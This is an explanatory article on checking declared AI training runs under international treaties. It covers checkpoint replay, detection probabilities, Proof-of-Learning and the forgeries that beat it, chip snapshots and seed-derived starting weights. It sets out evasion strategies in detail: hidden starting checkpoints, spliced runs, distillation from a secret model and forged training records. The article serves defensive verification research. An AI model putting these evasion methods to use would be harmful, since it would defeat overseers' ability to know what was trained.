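# How a State Could Hide AI Training Behind a Clean Declared Run, and What Would Expose It

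## What replaying a declared training run can prove

Verifying AI training means finding out what a company or state has trained when it may have reasons to misreport it. The problem comes up mostly in proposals for AI treaties. Two rival states might agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to train any on data about weapons, but neither is likely to hold back for long without a way to check on the other. In one family of proposals, each party declares its large training runs, and an inspector repeats randomly chosen pieces of them on trusted computers. A run passes if those pieces produce the declared results.

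How much such a pass proves depends on who is being inspected, and a state has money, chips and time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) develops an early version of the scheme for treaties, using two terms from computer security. The Prover, here usually a state, trains the model and declares the run. The Verifier, which may be a rival state or an international inspectorate, checks the declaration. Shavit assumes the Prover is a "covert adversary", meaning it will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. The worry is therefore more about a state that welcomes inspectors and gives them a record that passes than about one that turns them away.

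### How training works

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them in steps. At each step the computer takes the next batch of text from the training data, measures how badly the model predicts it, works out a small correction to each weight that would have improved the prediction, and moves the weights a little in that direction. The rule that turns these corrections into updates, called the optimizer, usually keeps running averages of past corrections, so each update depends on those averages as well as on the current weights and batch.

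Developers already save periodic checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. A checkpoint that someone else can resume from must hold more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), also stores the optimizer's running averages, the position in the schedule of settings, the state of the random number generator and the current place in the data. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can diverge from the original even though the saved weights look plausible.

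In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (word fragments), for a total of about 8.8 billion. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of roughly half a billion tokens each, where a segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. A run covered by a treaty would be far larger but would divide in the same way.

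### What a state declares and what the Verifier re-runs

The declaration is a training transcript consisting of the data in order, the settings, and the sequence of checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes that states declare model weights, data, training code and intermediate results for large-scale uses of AI chips, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

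These are among the most valuable secrets an AI developer has, and no state will give them to a rival. Shavit therefore proposes that the Prover hand over only hashes at first. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file. Publishing a hash therefore commits the Prover to the file in advance without revealing it. Later the Prover loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs the tests, and reports whether they succeeded.

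The central test is replay. The Verifier draws some segments at random. For each one it loads the starting checkpoint, feeds in the declared batches in the declared order under the declared settings, and compares where the weights end up with the next checkpoint in the transcript. On ordinary hardware the two will not agree exactly, because small variations in how chips carry out the arithmetic build up over many steps. The Verifier therefore needs a tolerance. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the reported checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the replayed one, Choi and colleagues compute

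error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

which is the gap between the replayed and reported endpoints, divided by the average distance the weights travelled to reach them. A segment passes if the error stays below a chosen limit. A strict limit rejects some honest runs, and a loose one lets some forgeries through.

The Prover has to commit to the whole transcript before it learns which segments the Verifier will draw. This order is easy to get wrong. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck*, a replay scheme for scientific work, that if a fixed number of draws are revealed gradually during training, the trainer can wait for the last one and then fabricate the rest of the run without risking detection.

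The Verifier samples the run instead of repeating all of it mainly to limit cost. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely repeated entire runs would spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined.

### What one successful replay establishes

If a sampled segment passes, the Verifier knows that training from the given starting checkpoint, with the given data and settings, leads to the next checkpoint. This result is conditional on the starting checkpoint, data and settings, all of which the Prover supplied.

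The Verifier therefore has not learned where the starting checkpoint came from. Xia and colleagues state that if someone tampers with the state of a run at one point, every later step can still replay correctly, because the trainer computed it correctly from the altered state. A valid hash does not help either, since it can confirm that the checkpoint is unchanged since it was hashed but doesn't show how the checkpoint was produced.

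The Verifier also does not learn from the replay who wrote the data. It can search the batches inside the trusted cluster for, say, code that exploits security holes, but the replay gives the same result whoever or whatever produced the text. Xia and colleagues' audit does not cover harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to. Since a replay uses the files of only one run, it gives no information about what else the state's chips were training that month.

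Choi and colleagues call a transcript faithful if the declared training could have produced the declared checkpoints, and unique if the Prover could not find another dataset that would also have led, by legitimate training, to the same final weights. Replay tests faithfulness but does very little to establish uniqueness. In their example, a cheater takes the finished model and declares its weights to be the starting weights, so the transcript contains no training for replay to check. To rule this out, the Verifier needs restrictions on which runs are admissible, for instance that the starting weights be derived from a committed seed, a short number fixed by a checkable rule.

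### The odds of catching a forged segment

Within its limits, random replay can be very effective, and the odds are easy to work out. Say a run has m segments, of which b are forged, in the sense that a replay of them would fail. The Verifier replays k different segments chosen at random. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k segments out of m, all equally likely, and the cheater escapes only if the choice falls entirely within the m − b honest ones, which can happen in C(m − b, k) ways. Hence

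P(caught) = 1 − C(m − b, k) / C(m, k)

If the Verifier replays 20 of 1,000 segments at random and 100 of the 1,000 are forged, it catches the forgery about 88% of the time. Each draw has about a 90% chance of missing the forged segments, so the chance that all 20 miss is about 12%. The detection rate drops to 18% if ten segments are forged, and to 2% (20/1,000) if only one is.

The same calculation appears across the auditing literature. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing fine-tuning and use of proprietary models, gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one compromised block when 100 of 1,000 are compromised and ten are checked. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking ten steps in a 200-step run has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and about a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten are bad.

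Nguyen and colleagues tested these odds on tiny networks, with at most 500,000 weights. Their simulated cheater trained honestly at first and then fabricated the rest of the run. When a tenth of the run was fabricated and the Verifier drew ten segments, at most about 35% of the fakes should have escaped. The measured figure was between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of network. The 49% looks mostly like bad luck, because in 21 of that network's 22 escapes the Verifier drew no fabricated segment. In the other escape, which is more troubling, the Verifier drew a segment that was part real and part fake, and the segment passed because noisy hardware had forced a generous tolerance. In the formula, b counts only forgeries bad enough to fail, so a loose tolerance can shrink it.

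By the same formula, a Verifier must replay far more segments when forgeries are rare. To have a 90% chance of finding a single forged segment among 1,000, it must replay 900, which is almost as much work as replaying them all. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for tampering with compressed model files, where the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the total number of pieces divided by the number altered.

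A small chance of detection may still deter cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argues that the threat is larger than the probability in any one round suggests, because a single detection destroys trust for good. That seems right for a cloud company that could lose customers, but it is less reassuring for a state that wants one dangerous model and faces a 2% chance of exposure. Ten further inspections of the same transcript, each with 20 fresh draws, would raise the total chance of exposure to only about 20%.

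### Three strategies, counted by forged segments

A state that slipped undeclared data into every tenth segment would face an 88% chance of being caught. A sensible cheater would try to keep b, the share of segments containing undeclared data, as low as possible, and could do so in at least three ways.

A declared run can begin from a hidden starting checkpoint. The state has already trained or obtained a model, and it declares a run that starts from those weights as though they had no earlier training. All the training after that point is genuine, so it replays correctly. The only false entry in the record is the origin of the first checkpoint.

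A state can splice two training runs, joining the early checkpoints of one to the late checkpoints of the other (the literature also calls this "gluing"). Every segment is real except the one that bridges the join, where the declared data does not lead from the last checkpoint of one run to the next checkpoint of the other. Baker and colleagues accept that random sampling is unlikely to select this segment, and prefer tests that take little enough compute for the Verifier to apply them to every segment. A splice needs a forged segment only if the Verifier requires each segment to start exactly where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their protocol as described does not require this, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the hashes of neighbouring checkpoints would prevent this.

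The state can also distil, using a secret model (the teacher) to generate training data for the declared model (the student). The student starts from properly random weights, and the state carries out every step as declared, on the declared data. Again no segment is forged, but the record omits where the data came from.

| Strategy | What is false or missing in the record | Forged segments (of 1,000) | Chance that 20 replays catch it |
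|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data in every tenth segment | Part of the data | 100 | about 88% |
| Splice | The step across the join, and the later run's earlier history | 1 | 2% |
| Hidden starting checkpoint | The origin of the first checkpoint | 0 | 0% |
| Distillation from a secret model | The origin of the data | 0 | 0% |

The zeros do not depend on the sample size, because when b = 0 the formula gives zero for every k, including k = m. A Verifier could replay the whole run and still find nothing wrong, so exposing a hidden start or a secret teacher requires some other kind of check.

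### What the cheater wants

Choi and colleagues include a table of what a Verifier might want to check, why a Prover would lie about it, and what would count as catching the lie. Some rows matter more to courts and customers than to a treaty, such as whether a developer used a particular copyrighted text. Another covers a Prover who claims more training than took place, which is the opposite of hiding it. Three of the aims are most relevant to a state hiding dangerous work.

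The most straightforward deception is to hide total compute. If oversight begins above some amount of training, the state wants to report less training than it did. Choi and colleagues count the Verifier as successful here if, given a declared number of data points, it can tell whether the true number was larger by some chosen factor. Shavit describes a crude version of the cheat, in which a Prover reports one long run as several short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the one before it stopped, so that each replays correctly and stays under the limit.

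A state may instead want to hide forbidden training data, such as cyberattack code. It claims that the model learned only from permitted material, so that nobody thinks to test for the ability the model gained from the forbidden data.

The remaining aim is to give a secret model's abilities a legal origin. The nearest row in the table covers starting weights. A Prover may build on an earlier model to hide the extra data and compute behind it, or to save money by copying someone else's work. No row covers distillation, in which a model gains its abilities from training data written by another model. A state with a working secret model would still have a reason to do this, because running a model for millions of users takes many chips, and inspectors watch chips. Baker and colleagues list, among the constraints a Verifier could impose, that any model in large-scale use must have a declared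 training history. Under a rule like that, a state that wants to use its secret model's abilities openly needs a clean record for them.

The strategies differ in cost. A hidden start costs almost nothing beyond the hidden training, because the declared run continues from it. A splice conceals the same things but also needs a second, presentable run leading up to the join. Distillation costs the most, because the state pays for the teacher and then for a complete declared run. The student also gets only what it learns from the teacher's output. These costs may not deter a state, and Shavit allows for a Prover willing to pay double the cost of training to escape detection.

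Unless the state copied its secret model from someone else, all three strategies also require undeclared compute, which is computation the Prover has not reported, at a known or hidden site. Baker and colleagues treat searching for it as a separate task from checking declared runs. The Verifier has to confirm that the declared work accounts for the use of the data centres it knows about, and that no other large ones exist.

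## Replay checks and forged records, 2020 to early 2023

The earliest replay schemes dealt with smaller problems than treaty verification, namely tampering in training data and disputes over who owned a model. In an ownership dispute, the cheat is an outsider trying to save money. Researchers were forging records that passed the ownership check within months of its publication. A state hiding its own training run knows more than those forgers did and can spend more.

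### Sampling checkpoints to catch poisoned data

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) addresses poisoning, an attack in which someone manipulates a model by adding specially made examples to its training data. Tests on the finished model will probably miss this because nobody can try every possible input, so Berghoff, then at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposed checking the training process instead.

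The trainer records the initial weights, the settings and the examples in each batch, and commits to all of it with a hash tree. It hashes each item, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains, which it signs. Later the trainer can show that any one item belongs to the record by supplying a few intermediate hashes (about 12 for 2,500 items, if the tree joins hashes in pairs), without revealing the other items.

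A Verifier could repeat the whole run and check it against the tree, but that takes as much compute as the original training and exposes all the data. If the tree also holds checkpoints, the Verifier can use less compute by replaying only some of the segments between them. The trainer must not know in advance which ones. Berghoff calculated the odds in the same way as in the previous section. If five of 2,500 segments are false and the Verifier replays 50, it misses all five about 90% of the time.

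Those odds are based on the number of segments, and a segment can contain any amount of training. A trainer can declare an ordinary number of steps for a segment that really took far more, and put all the poisoned data there. The Verifier can confirm the number of steps only by replaying that segment, so a single false segment could hide a great deal of training. Berghoff suggested drawing segments more often if their weights changed unusually much. An attacker could even out the changes by falsifying the neighbouring checkpoints too, but each extra false segment is another one that a random draw might hit.

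### How Proof-of-Learning checks a record

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) used replay as evidence that someone had done the work of training a model. A person who steals a finished model has its weights but not the checkpoints and data order that led to them, so an owner who kept that record can use it to prove ownership. A company that outsources training to other people's computers can use the same record to check that the training was done.

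The check has four steps.

1. The Verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. For each layer of the network, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the spread of the weights with the random distribution that the trainer claims to have used. A trainer who started from an existing model must supply a record for that model as well, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust.
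2. The Verifier selects segments. Within each epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, it ranks the segments by how far the weights moved and takes the Q largest.
3. The Verifier replays each selected segment, after checking the data against the signatures in the record.
4. The Verifier measures the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones, and accepts the segment if the distance is no more than a tolerance δ.

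The tolerance has to be larger than the error that honest replay produces but smaller than a reference distance, the gap between two models that independent parties train on the same data. If the tolerance exceeded that distance, the Verifier might accept an unrelated model as a successful replay.

Jia and colleagues tested this on two small image classifiers, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. Replaying a single step of the smaller network produced an error of about 0.1% of the reference distance. Repeating the entire run, with the same start and data order, produced a model about 95% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Noise in the hardware and software therefore makes a long replay nearly useless as evidence, although Berghoff had treated training as deterministic. Settings that force more predictable arithmetic reduced the 95% to 57%, but they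 required much more computation, lowered accuracy somewhat, and did not help the larger network. The 2026 proposals for exact replay are meant to remove this noise. In 2021, the practical solution was to keep segments short.

The test of the starting weights worked well against crude cheating. On average, at least one layer failed after seven training steps on the smaller network, or one on the larger, when the models were still barely better at classifying images than random guessing. A Prover who simply relabelled a trained model as a random start would almost certainly fail, so the test helps detect a hidden starting checkpoint, which replay alone can never do.

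### Four kinds of spoof

Jia and colleagues use "spoof" for a forged record that passes verification and costs less than honest training. They distinguish four kinds:

- A retraining-based spoof reproduces the owner's record exactly.
- A stochastic spoof is a different record, also valid, that leads to the same final weights.
- A structurally correct spoof is an invalid record that passes anyway.
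- A distillation-based spoof is a valid record for a modified copy of the model that performs equally well. Despite the name, the copy need not have learned from the original's outputs.

A state would probably find the stochastic spoof most useful, because a second valid training history would let it declare permitted data for a model trained on forbidden data.

Jia and colleagues argued that hardware noise makes it impossible to reproduce a training run exactly. They also tried to work backwards from the finished weights to plausible starting weights. Each backward step needed at least as much computation as a training step, and the starting weights they reached failed the randomness test. They conjectured, but could not prove, that every such attempt must take this much computation.

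Their splicing test is closer to the state's problem. They joined the opening of a fresh run to a finished model, leaving one false step among thousands. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so a Verifier that replayed the largest step in each epoch, 200 steps in all, would find it. Replaying 200 steps picked at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the join.

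The rule works only if the forger hasn't prepared for it. Jia and colleagues pointed out that a forger who knows Q could arrange for genuine steps to be the largest ones. They suggested raising Q, also checking some randomly chosen steps, and periodically checking that the model's accuracy is plausible. But raising Q far enough to be safe amounts to replaying the run.

### Forged records that passed

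*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) appeared in August 2021, five months after Proof-of-Learning, and reported forged records that passed the earlier paper's check. The forged records contained invented intermediate checkpoints and training images with changes too small to see. The experiments used the same two kinds of network on the same images, and a third network trained on ten categories from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

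Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations for the first two networks, one for each training step. The forgeries took less time and storage than honest training, provided the forged history was neither too short nor too long. They still took less time when the forger used the weakest of four chips and the honest trainer used the strongest. Zhang and colleagues also gave the forger different images from those the owner had trained on, so that the Verifier couldn't compare the two datasets to see which was an altered copy, and the forgeries still passed.

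They concluded that a Verifier could not stop the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps. This is convincing for the ImageNet network, where a forged history could have nearly 18,000 steps, compared with 20,200 for the honest one. It is less convincing for the smaller of the other two networks, where forging took more computation than honest training once the forged history reached about 6,000 steps, far fewer than the honest run's 78,000.

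A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included most of the team behind Proof-of-Learning, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the check was insecure but thought Zhang and colleagues had found the wrong reasons. One of the earlier attacks had not worked for either team. The others relied on loose settings, such as segments of 100 steps with a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance. The Verifier chooses those settings, and when Fang and colleagues made both the segments and the tolerance ten times smaller, the forgery failed on one of the image sets.

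Although the researchers ruled out some of the known attacks, they then produced forgeries of their own that worked across different settings and did not need the owner's training data. By their estimate, these took a fraction of the resources that earlier forgeries had needed.

All of these experiments used image classifiers, the smallest with about 270,000 weights. The results are good evidence that the check was unsound, but they don't show how hard it would be to forge a record for a large language model.

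### Which assumptions failed

The randomness test checks the spread of values in each layer but not their positions within it. Zhang and colleagues chose starting weights based on the finished model while keeping the right spread, and the test accepted them. Passing the test therefore does not show that the weights came from a random process outside the trainer's control.

Jia and colleagues also oversimplified by using one fixed tolerance for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues observed that honest replay errors are usually larger early in training than late, so a tolerance wide enough for the early segments is too wide for the later ones, where the weights move less. If the tolerance is larger than that movement, a replay can move the weights in quite a different direction from the recorded step and still pass. Zhang and colleagues considered a tolerance that tightens as training proceeds,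 but thought a forger could adjust to it.

Fang and colleagues explained why choosing a better tolerance is hard. For any checkpoint, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts, say, 99% of honest replays. For a given way of forging, there is also a largest tolerance that accepts no more than, say, 1% of forgeries. If the first is higher than the second, no tolerance can meet both targets. Fang and colleagues proved under fairly mild assumptions that both numbers exist, but nobody knows how to calculate them, since the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training.

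They did find a better rule. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the replayed change, the Verifier accepts the step only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, the gap between the two changes has to be smaller than either change, so by the geometry of triangles they must point within 60 degrees of each other. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. They did not claim that it was optimal, and they left open whether a forger could get past the best possible rule. The error measure that Choi and colleagues adopted in 2023 similarly divides the replay gap by the distance the weights travelled.

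Selection by size failed because it is predictable. A forger who knows that the Verifier will replay the largest steps can make those steps genuine and falsify others. The check would need what Fang and colleagues call a representative subset, a set of steps chosen so that, if any step in the record is invalid, at least one step in the subset is invalid too. The only known way to get such a subset is to take the whole run. Random draws do not provide one, but the forger cannot predict which steps they will include.

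Proof-of-Learning also relies on the still unproven assumption that knowing the finished weights does not reduce the computation needed to produce a valid history. Fang and colleagues traced this assumption to open problems in learning theory, though they had no practical attack that exploited it. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without better understanding how training reaches a solution. Zhang and colleagues mention one alternative that avoids replay, a cryptographic proof that the entire computation took place, but the extra computation would be overwhelming.

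### A Prover who knows the true history

Shavit knew of both sets of attacks when he adapted the idea to treaties in March 2023. Using it for treaties puts a forger in a much stronger position.

| | Forger in Proof-of-Learning | Prover in Shavit's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Claim somebody else's model | Hide how it trained its own |
| Knowledge | Final weights and settings, usually the dataset | The complete true history |
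| Budget | Less than honest training | More than honest training, perhaps double |
| Success | Any record that passes | A passing record with substantially different data or settings |

Jia and colleagues' standard of security is that forging a record should cost at least as much as training. That would deter a thief, who has no reason to forge a record if training costs less. But a state might pay that much for a model that the treaty forbids, so the standard would not deter it.

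This Prover is a covert adversary, so it has to keep looking innocent. Shavit took the term "covert adversary" from a 2007 cryptography paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. This constraint assumes that refusing an inspection is incriminating, much as it would be in a financial audit, so the Verifier does not need to force its way in. The assumption does not cover a state that appears compliant until its model is ready and then leaves the treaty. It also leaves open how much risk of exposure such a state would accept.

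Shavit calls the thing the Verifier needs a Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It consists of a protocol R, which the Prover follows while training and reporting, and a protocol V, which the Verifier uses to accept or reject the result. A forged transcript differs substantially from the true one in its data, counted as examples added or removed, or in its settings. It need not describe any real training at all. The definition then has three parts:

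- V accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The pair is J-efficient if V takes at most J time.
- The pair is F-hard if no algorithm that starts from the true transcript and runs in less than F time can produce a forgery that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

Suppose the original training took an amount of computation H. A Verifier would like F to be many times H and J to be a small fraction of H, because states are more likely to accept a 1% overhead than a 20% one. If J were 0.01H and F were 10H, checking would take 1% as much computation as training, and the Verifier would catch any forgery that used less computation than ten training runs with probability at least δ₂. The definition doesn't specify δ₂, which matters because cheating would be reckless if δ₂ were 0.9, but a determined state might risk it if δ₂ were 0.02.

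The definition treats a hidden starting checkpoint as a forgery, because the declared transcript omits the data used in the secret part of the training. It does not cover distillation, because the student model's transcript is true and even a perfect protocol would accept it.

Shavit had no protocol that met the definition. He thought finding one would be harder than securing Proof-of-Learning, because the forger has the true transcript and a larger budget, and even Proof-of-Learning relied on rules of thumb. He did have several ways to make forgery harder.

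### Tying the record to the chips

A transcript is easier to forge if it only has to be internally consistent. Shavit proposed also checking it against traces left on the chips that did the training. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a shard, a slice of the model containing millions or billions of weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause training, copy its shard to the Prover's own storage, and save a hash of the shard where the Prover could not alter it. If the times were predictable, the Prover could swap in false weights just beforehand.

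Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the Prover would have to produce the matching shard and a transcript that leads to it. The shard's exact values depend on the whole history of the run, so another run has practically no chance of producing them by accident.

The odds depend on how many chips the hidden run used. Let n be that number, C the number of chips the Prover owns, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the length of the run in days. The chance that one inspected chip holds evidence is

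q = (n / C) · (1 − e^(−fT))

where the first factor is the chance of picking a chip from the run, and the second is the chance that this chip saved at least one snapshot. After s inspections the chance of having found evidence is 1 − (1 − q)^s. In one of Shavit's examples, the Prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and uses about 3,800 of them for 30 days, enough for a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, q is about 3.6%. Some 63 inspections a month, or 771 a year, would then find evidence with 90% probability.

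A larger hidden run leaves more evidence here, whereas one false segment in a spliced record can hide any amount of training. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the Prover's chance of detection by less than 5%, since inspectors then have more time to find the chips. The calculation applies only to runs at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation.

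Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors worldwide could catch runs of about this size among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The hardware is the weak point, because a capable state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for signs of tampering. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 might lack the necessary security features. Many chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would apply only to chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor.

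If the snapshots work, a secret run on monitored chips leaves hashes that the Prover cannot explain with a clean transcript. This applies to a hidden start, the hidden half of a splice and a secret teacher. A state would have to do the secret work on chips that are exempt or unknown to the Verifier.

### Commitments, secret tests and seeded starts

The Prover could also commit to its settings and training data before training starts, with the chip firmware logging a hash of them. The Prover would not yet know what weights the run will pass through or when the snapshots will happen, so it could not prepare a false history that ends at the right snapshot. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, so the training data does not exist in advance.

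Early commitment is meant to catch training histories invented after the fact, like those of Zhang and colleagues. It does little against a state that finishes its secret model before committing to the declared run, because that state can then carry out everything it commits to.

Shavit also proposed that the Verifier keep some of its tests secret. Fang and colleagues had assumed a forger who knows the tolerance and how the Verifier selects segments. Under a treaty, the Prover might have to commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests it will face. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. Even an imperfect test might deter a covert adversary, which has to worry about tests it has not thought of. But this advantage may fade as the tests are used, because they run on a cluster that both sides must trust with the Prover's secrets, and the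 Prover will want to know what is running there.

The remaining measure deals with a long training run that a Prover reports as several short ones. If the treaty caps the compute for any single run, a state that wants to use four times that much can train one model continuously and report it as five runs, each a little under the cap. The chip snapshots match these records too, because the only false claim is that the runs were separate.

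One solution is Jia and colleagues' chain of trust, which would let the Verifier require a record for each starting model and add up the compute along the chain. Shavit proposed a simpler rule, that every run must generate its initial weights from a short seed using a known pseudorandom generator. The Verifier can then confirm where the starting weights came from instead of judging whether they look random. The final weights of a previous run would fail this check, because the Prover would have no short seed that generates them.

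## Committing the random start, 2023 onward

A state that uses a hidden starting checkpoint leaves the secret part of its training out of the declaration. Suppose it trains for 900 segments on forbidden data, then 100 on ordinary text, and declares only the last 100. All 100 replay correctly because the state did that training as declared. The forbidden data influenced every checkpoint in the record, but only through the starting weights, and replay doesn't check how those were produced.

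Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar raised the same problem in a commercial setting in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023). They proposed a public trust that would license training data to AI developers. The trust would need to know that a developer had used no other data, but a developer could train on its own scraped text first and then on the trust's data. To detect this, they suggested Jia and colleagues' statistical test of whether the starting weights look random, but Zhang and colleagues had already beaten that test with specially chosen weights.

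Undisguised secret weights would be easy to spot, because the model would predict text well from the first step, when a random model does no better than chance. Chan and colleagues also suggest using scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the amount of training, to compare a model's performance with the amount of data its developer requested. A model that performs far better than its declared training explains has probably had more training. But better training methods could have the same effect, so this is little more than a reason for suspicion.

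Shavit's rule that every run must start from a short seed would settle the matter for new models. Four months after proposing the rule, he worked out with Choi and Duvenaud how to generate the seed.

### Deriving the seed from the data

Choi and colleagues have the Prover compute the seed from the training data itself.

1. The Prover puts its training examples d₁, …, dₐ in some initial order and hashes each one.
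2. It joins the hashes end to end and adds s_rand, a 32-bit number of its own choice.
3. It hashes the resulting string to get the seed. With H for the hash function and ∘ for joining end to end,

   s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

4. It feeds s into two public pseudorandom generators. One produces the starting weights W₀, and the other produces the order in which training uses the examples. The last examples in that order stay out of training, so that the Verifier can compare how the model treats text it has and hasn't seen.

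The Verifier later repeats these steps, using either the examples or just their hashes, and rejects the transcript if the seed does not generate the declared W₀. This requires hashing each example once and generating the weights, which together take a trivial amount of compute compared with training. The Verifier confirms the data order less directly, through a statistical test of what each checkpoint has memorized.

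Including the data in the seed stops a state from swapping in a harmless dataset afterwards. If the state changes even one bit of the data, it gets a different seed, and therefore a different W₀ and an unrelated data order, neither of which matches its existing checkpoints.

The same feature blocks one of the Proof-of-Learning attacks, in which a forger who knows the current weights builds training examples to push them in a chosen direction. Here the forger must choose the examples before it can know the weights, and any later edit to the examples changes the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that examples that pushed almost any weights the same way would get around this, though they knew of no method for making them. Their argument also assumes that H is an ideal random function, which no real hash function is, and they leave the choice of a suitable replacement to later work.

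### Who chooses the seed

Under this scheme the Prover needs no contact with the Verifier before it starts training, which is convenient but leaves the Prover some choice of random start. The scheme includes a 32-bit number, s_rand, so that developers can repeat an experiment with different seeds, and this allows about 4.3 billion starts for each dataset. Changing a comma in the data gives the Prover another 4.3 billion.

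A Verifier could remove this choice by supplying the number itself. The Prover would commit to its dataset and then receive s_rand, which would leave it with one permitted start and prove that the run began after the date the number was issued. However, the state would have to give notice before every run. If the Prover instead picks a number and registers it before training, the Verifier learns the date but the Prover keeps its choice. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a scheme for certifying training records, assumes that the Verifier has the full initial state, including the optimizer's. Choi and colleagues' seed generates only the weights, so a treaty would also have to require the optimizer's running averages to start from zero.

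Who chooses the random seed hardly matters when the concern is a hidden starting checkpoint, because even a Prover that can pick any seed cannot find one that generates weights it has already trained.

### Why trained weights have no seed

A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, so its weights have 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) possible settings, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. A 256-bit seed, the length a common type of hash function produces, has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a number with 78 digits. Each seed generates one set of starting weights, so at most one setting in 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰ − 256) can come from a seed. The chance that a seed would generate the state's trained weights is negligible, and even if one did, the state would have no practical way to find it.

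The seed check covers only W₀, and those weights can be replaced at the first training step. PolyPythias is a public set of small language models, some of which supposedly differ from a model called Pythia-160M only in the seed for their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared some of those weights with Pythia-160M's and found that they did differ before training. The gap was about √2 times their overall size, as expected from independent random draws, which are almost at right angles to each other when there are so many weights. After one step, the weights matched Pythia-160M's exactly, apparently because something had reset them, and the finished models descended from the matching weights.

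This looks like a mistake rather than a deception, but a Verifier who had checked only the seed would have been wrong about where training began. A state could do the same on purpose by declaring a properly seeded W₀ and then switching to its secret weights. The seed rule still helps, because hiding the start now requires one forged segment, where before it required none. Replay can, at least in principle, catch that segment.

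### Could a seed train to a chosen model?

In a subtler forgery, the state would search for a valid seed from which honest training on harmless data ends at the secret model's weights. Every check would pass, because the recorded training would be real. Choi and colleagues argue informally that no feasible search would find such a seed.

The search would be easy for a linear model with a single layer, because the training error forms one bowl and every start leads close to the same lowest point. A forger could take any permitted seed, adjust the data a little, and finish with roughly the same model. In networks with several layers, two honest runs from different random starts end at different and equally valid weights, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in SciCheck. They treat this as a nuisance because a Verifier cannot check a run just by training the model again from a new start, but Choi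 and colleagues rely on it for security.

The argument relies on a symmetry. Each layer of a neural network consists of units, which combine numbers from the layer below and pass on the result. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the model's list of weights but not its output. A hidden layer with b units can be arranged in b! such ways. For 1,000 units, that number has 2,568 digits, and the total for the whole network is the product of the numbers for each hidden layer.

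Training respects this symmetry. Let P be some rearrangement of the units, and let R(W₀) be the result of training from W₀ on a fixed sequence of data. Then

R(P(W₀)) = P(R(W₀))

which means that a rearranged start leads to a finish rearranged in the same way. The usual methods for drawing random weights favour no arrangement over another, so W₀ and P(W₀) are equally likely starts, and their finishes are equally likely too.

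Suppose N of these finishes are all more than 2r apart, and the forger needs to get within r of its target. Two points within r of the target can be at most 2r from each other, so no more than one of the N finishes is close enough. A random seed therefore has at most about a 1 in N chance of success. If N grows faster than any power of the number of weights, the forger would need an infeasible number of attempts. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out where a seed leads is to train from it, so each attempt takes a full training run.

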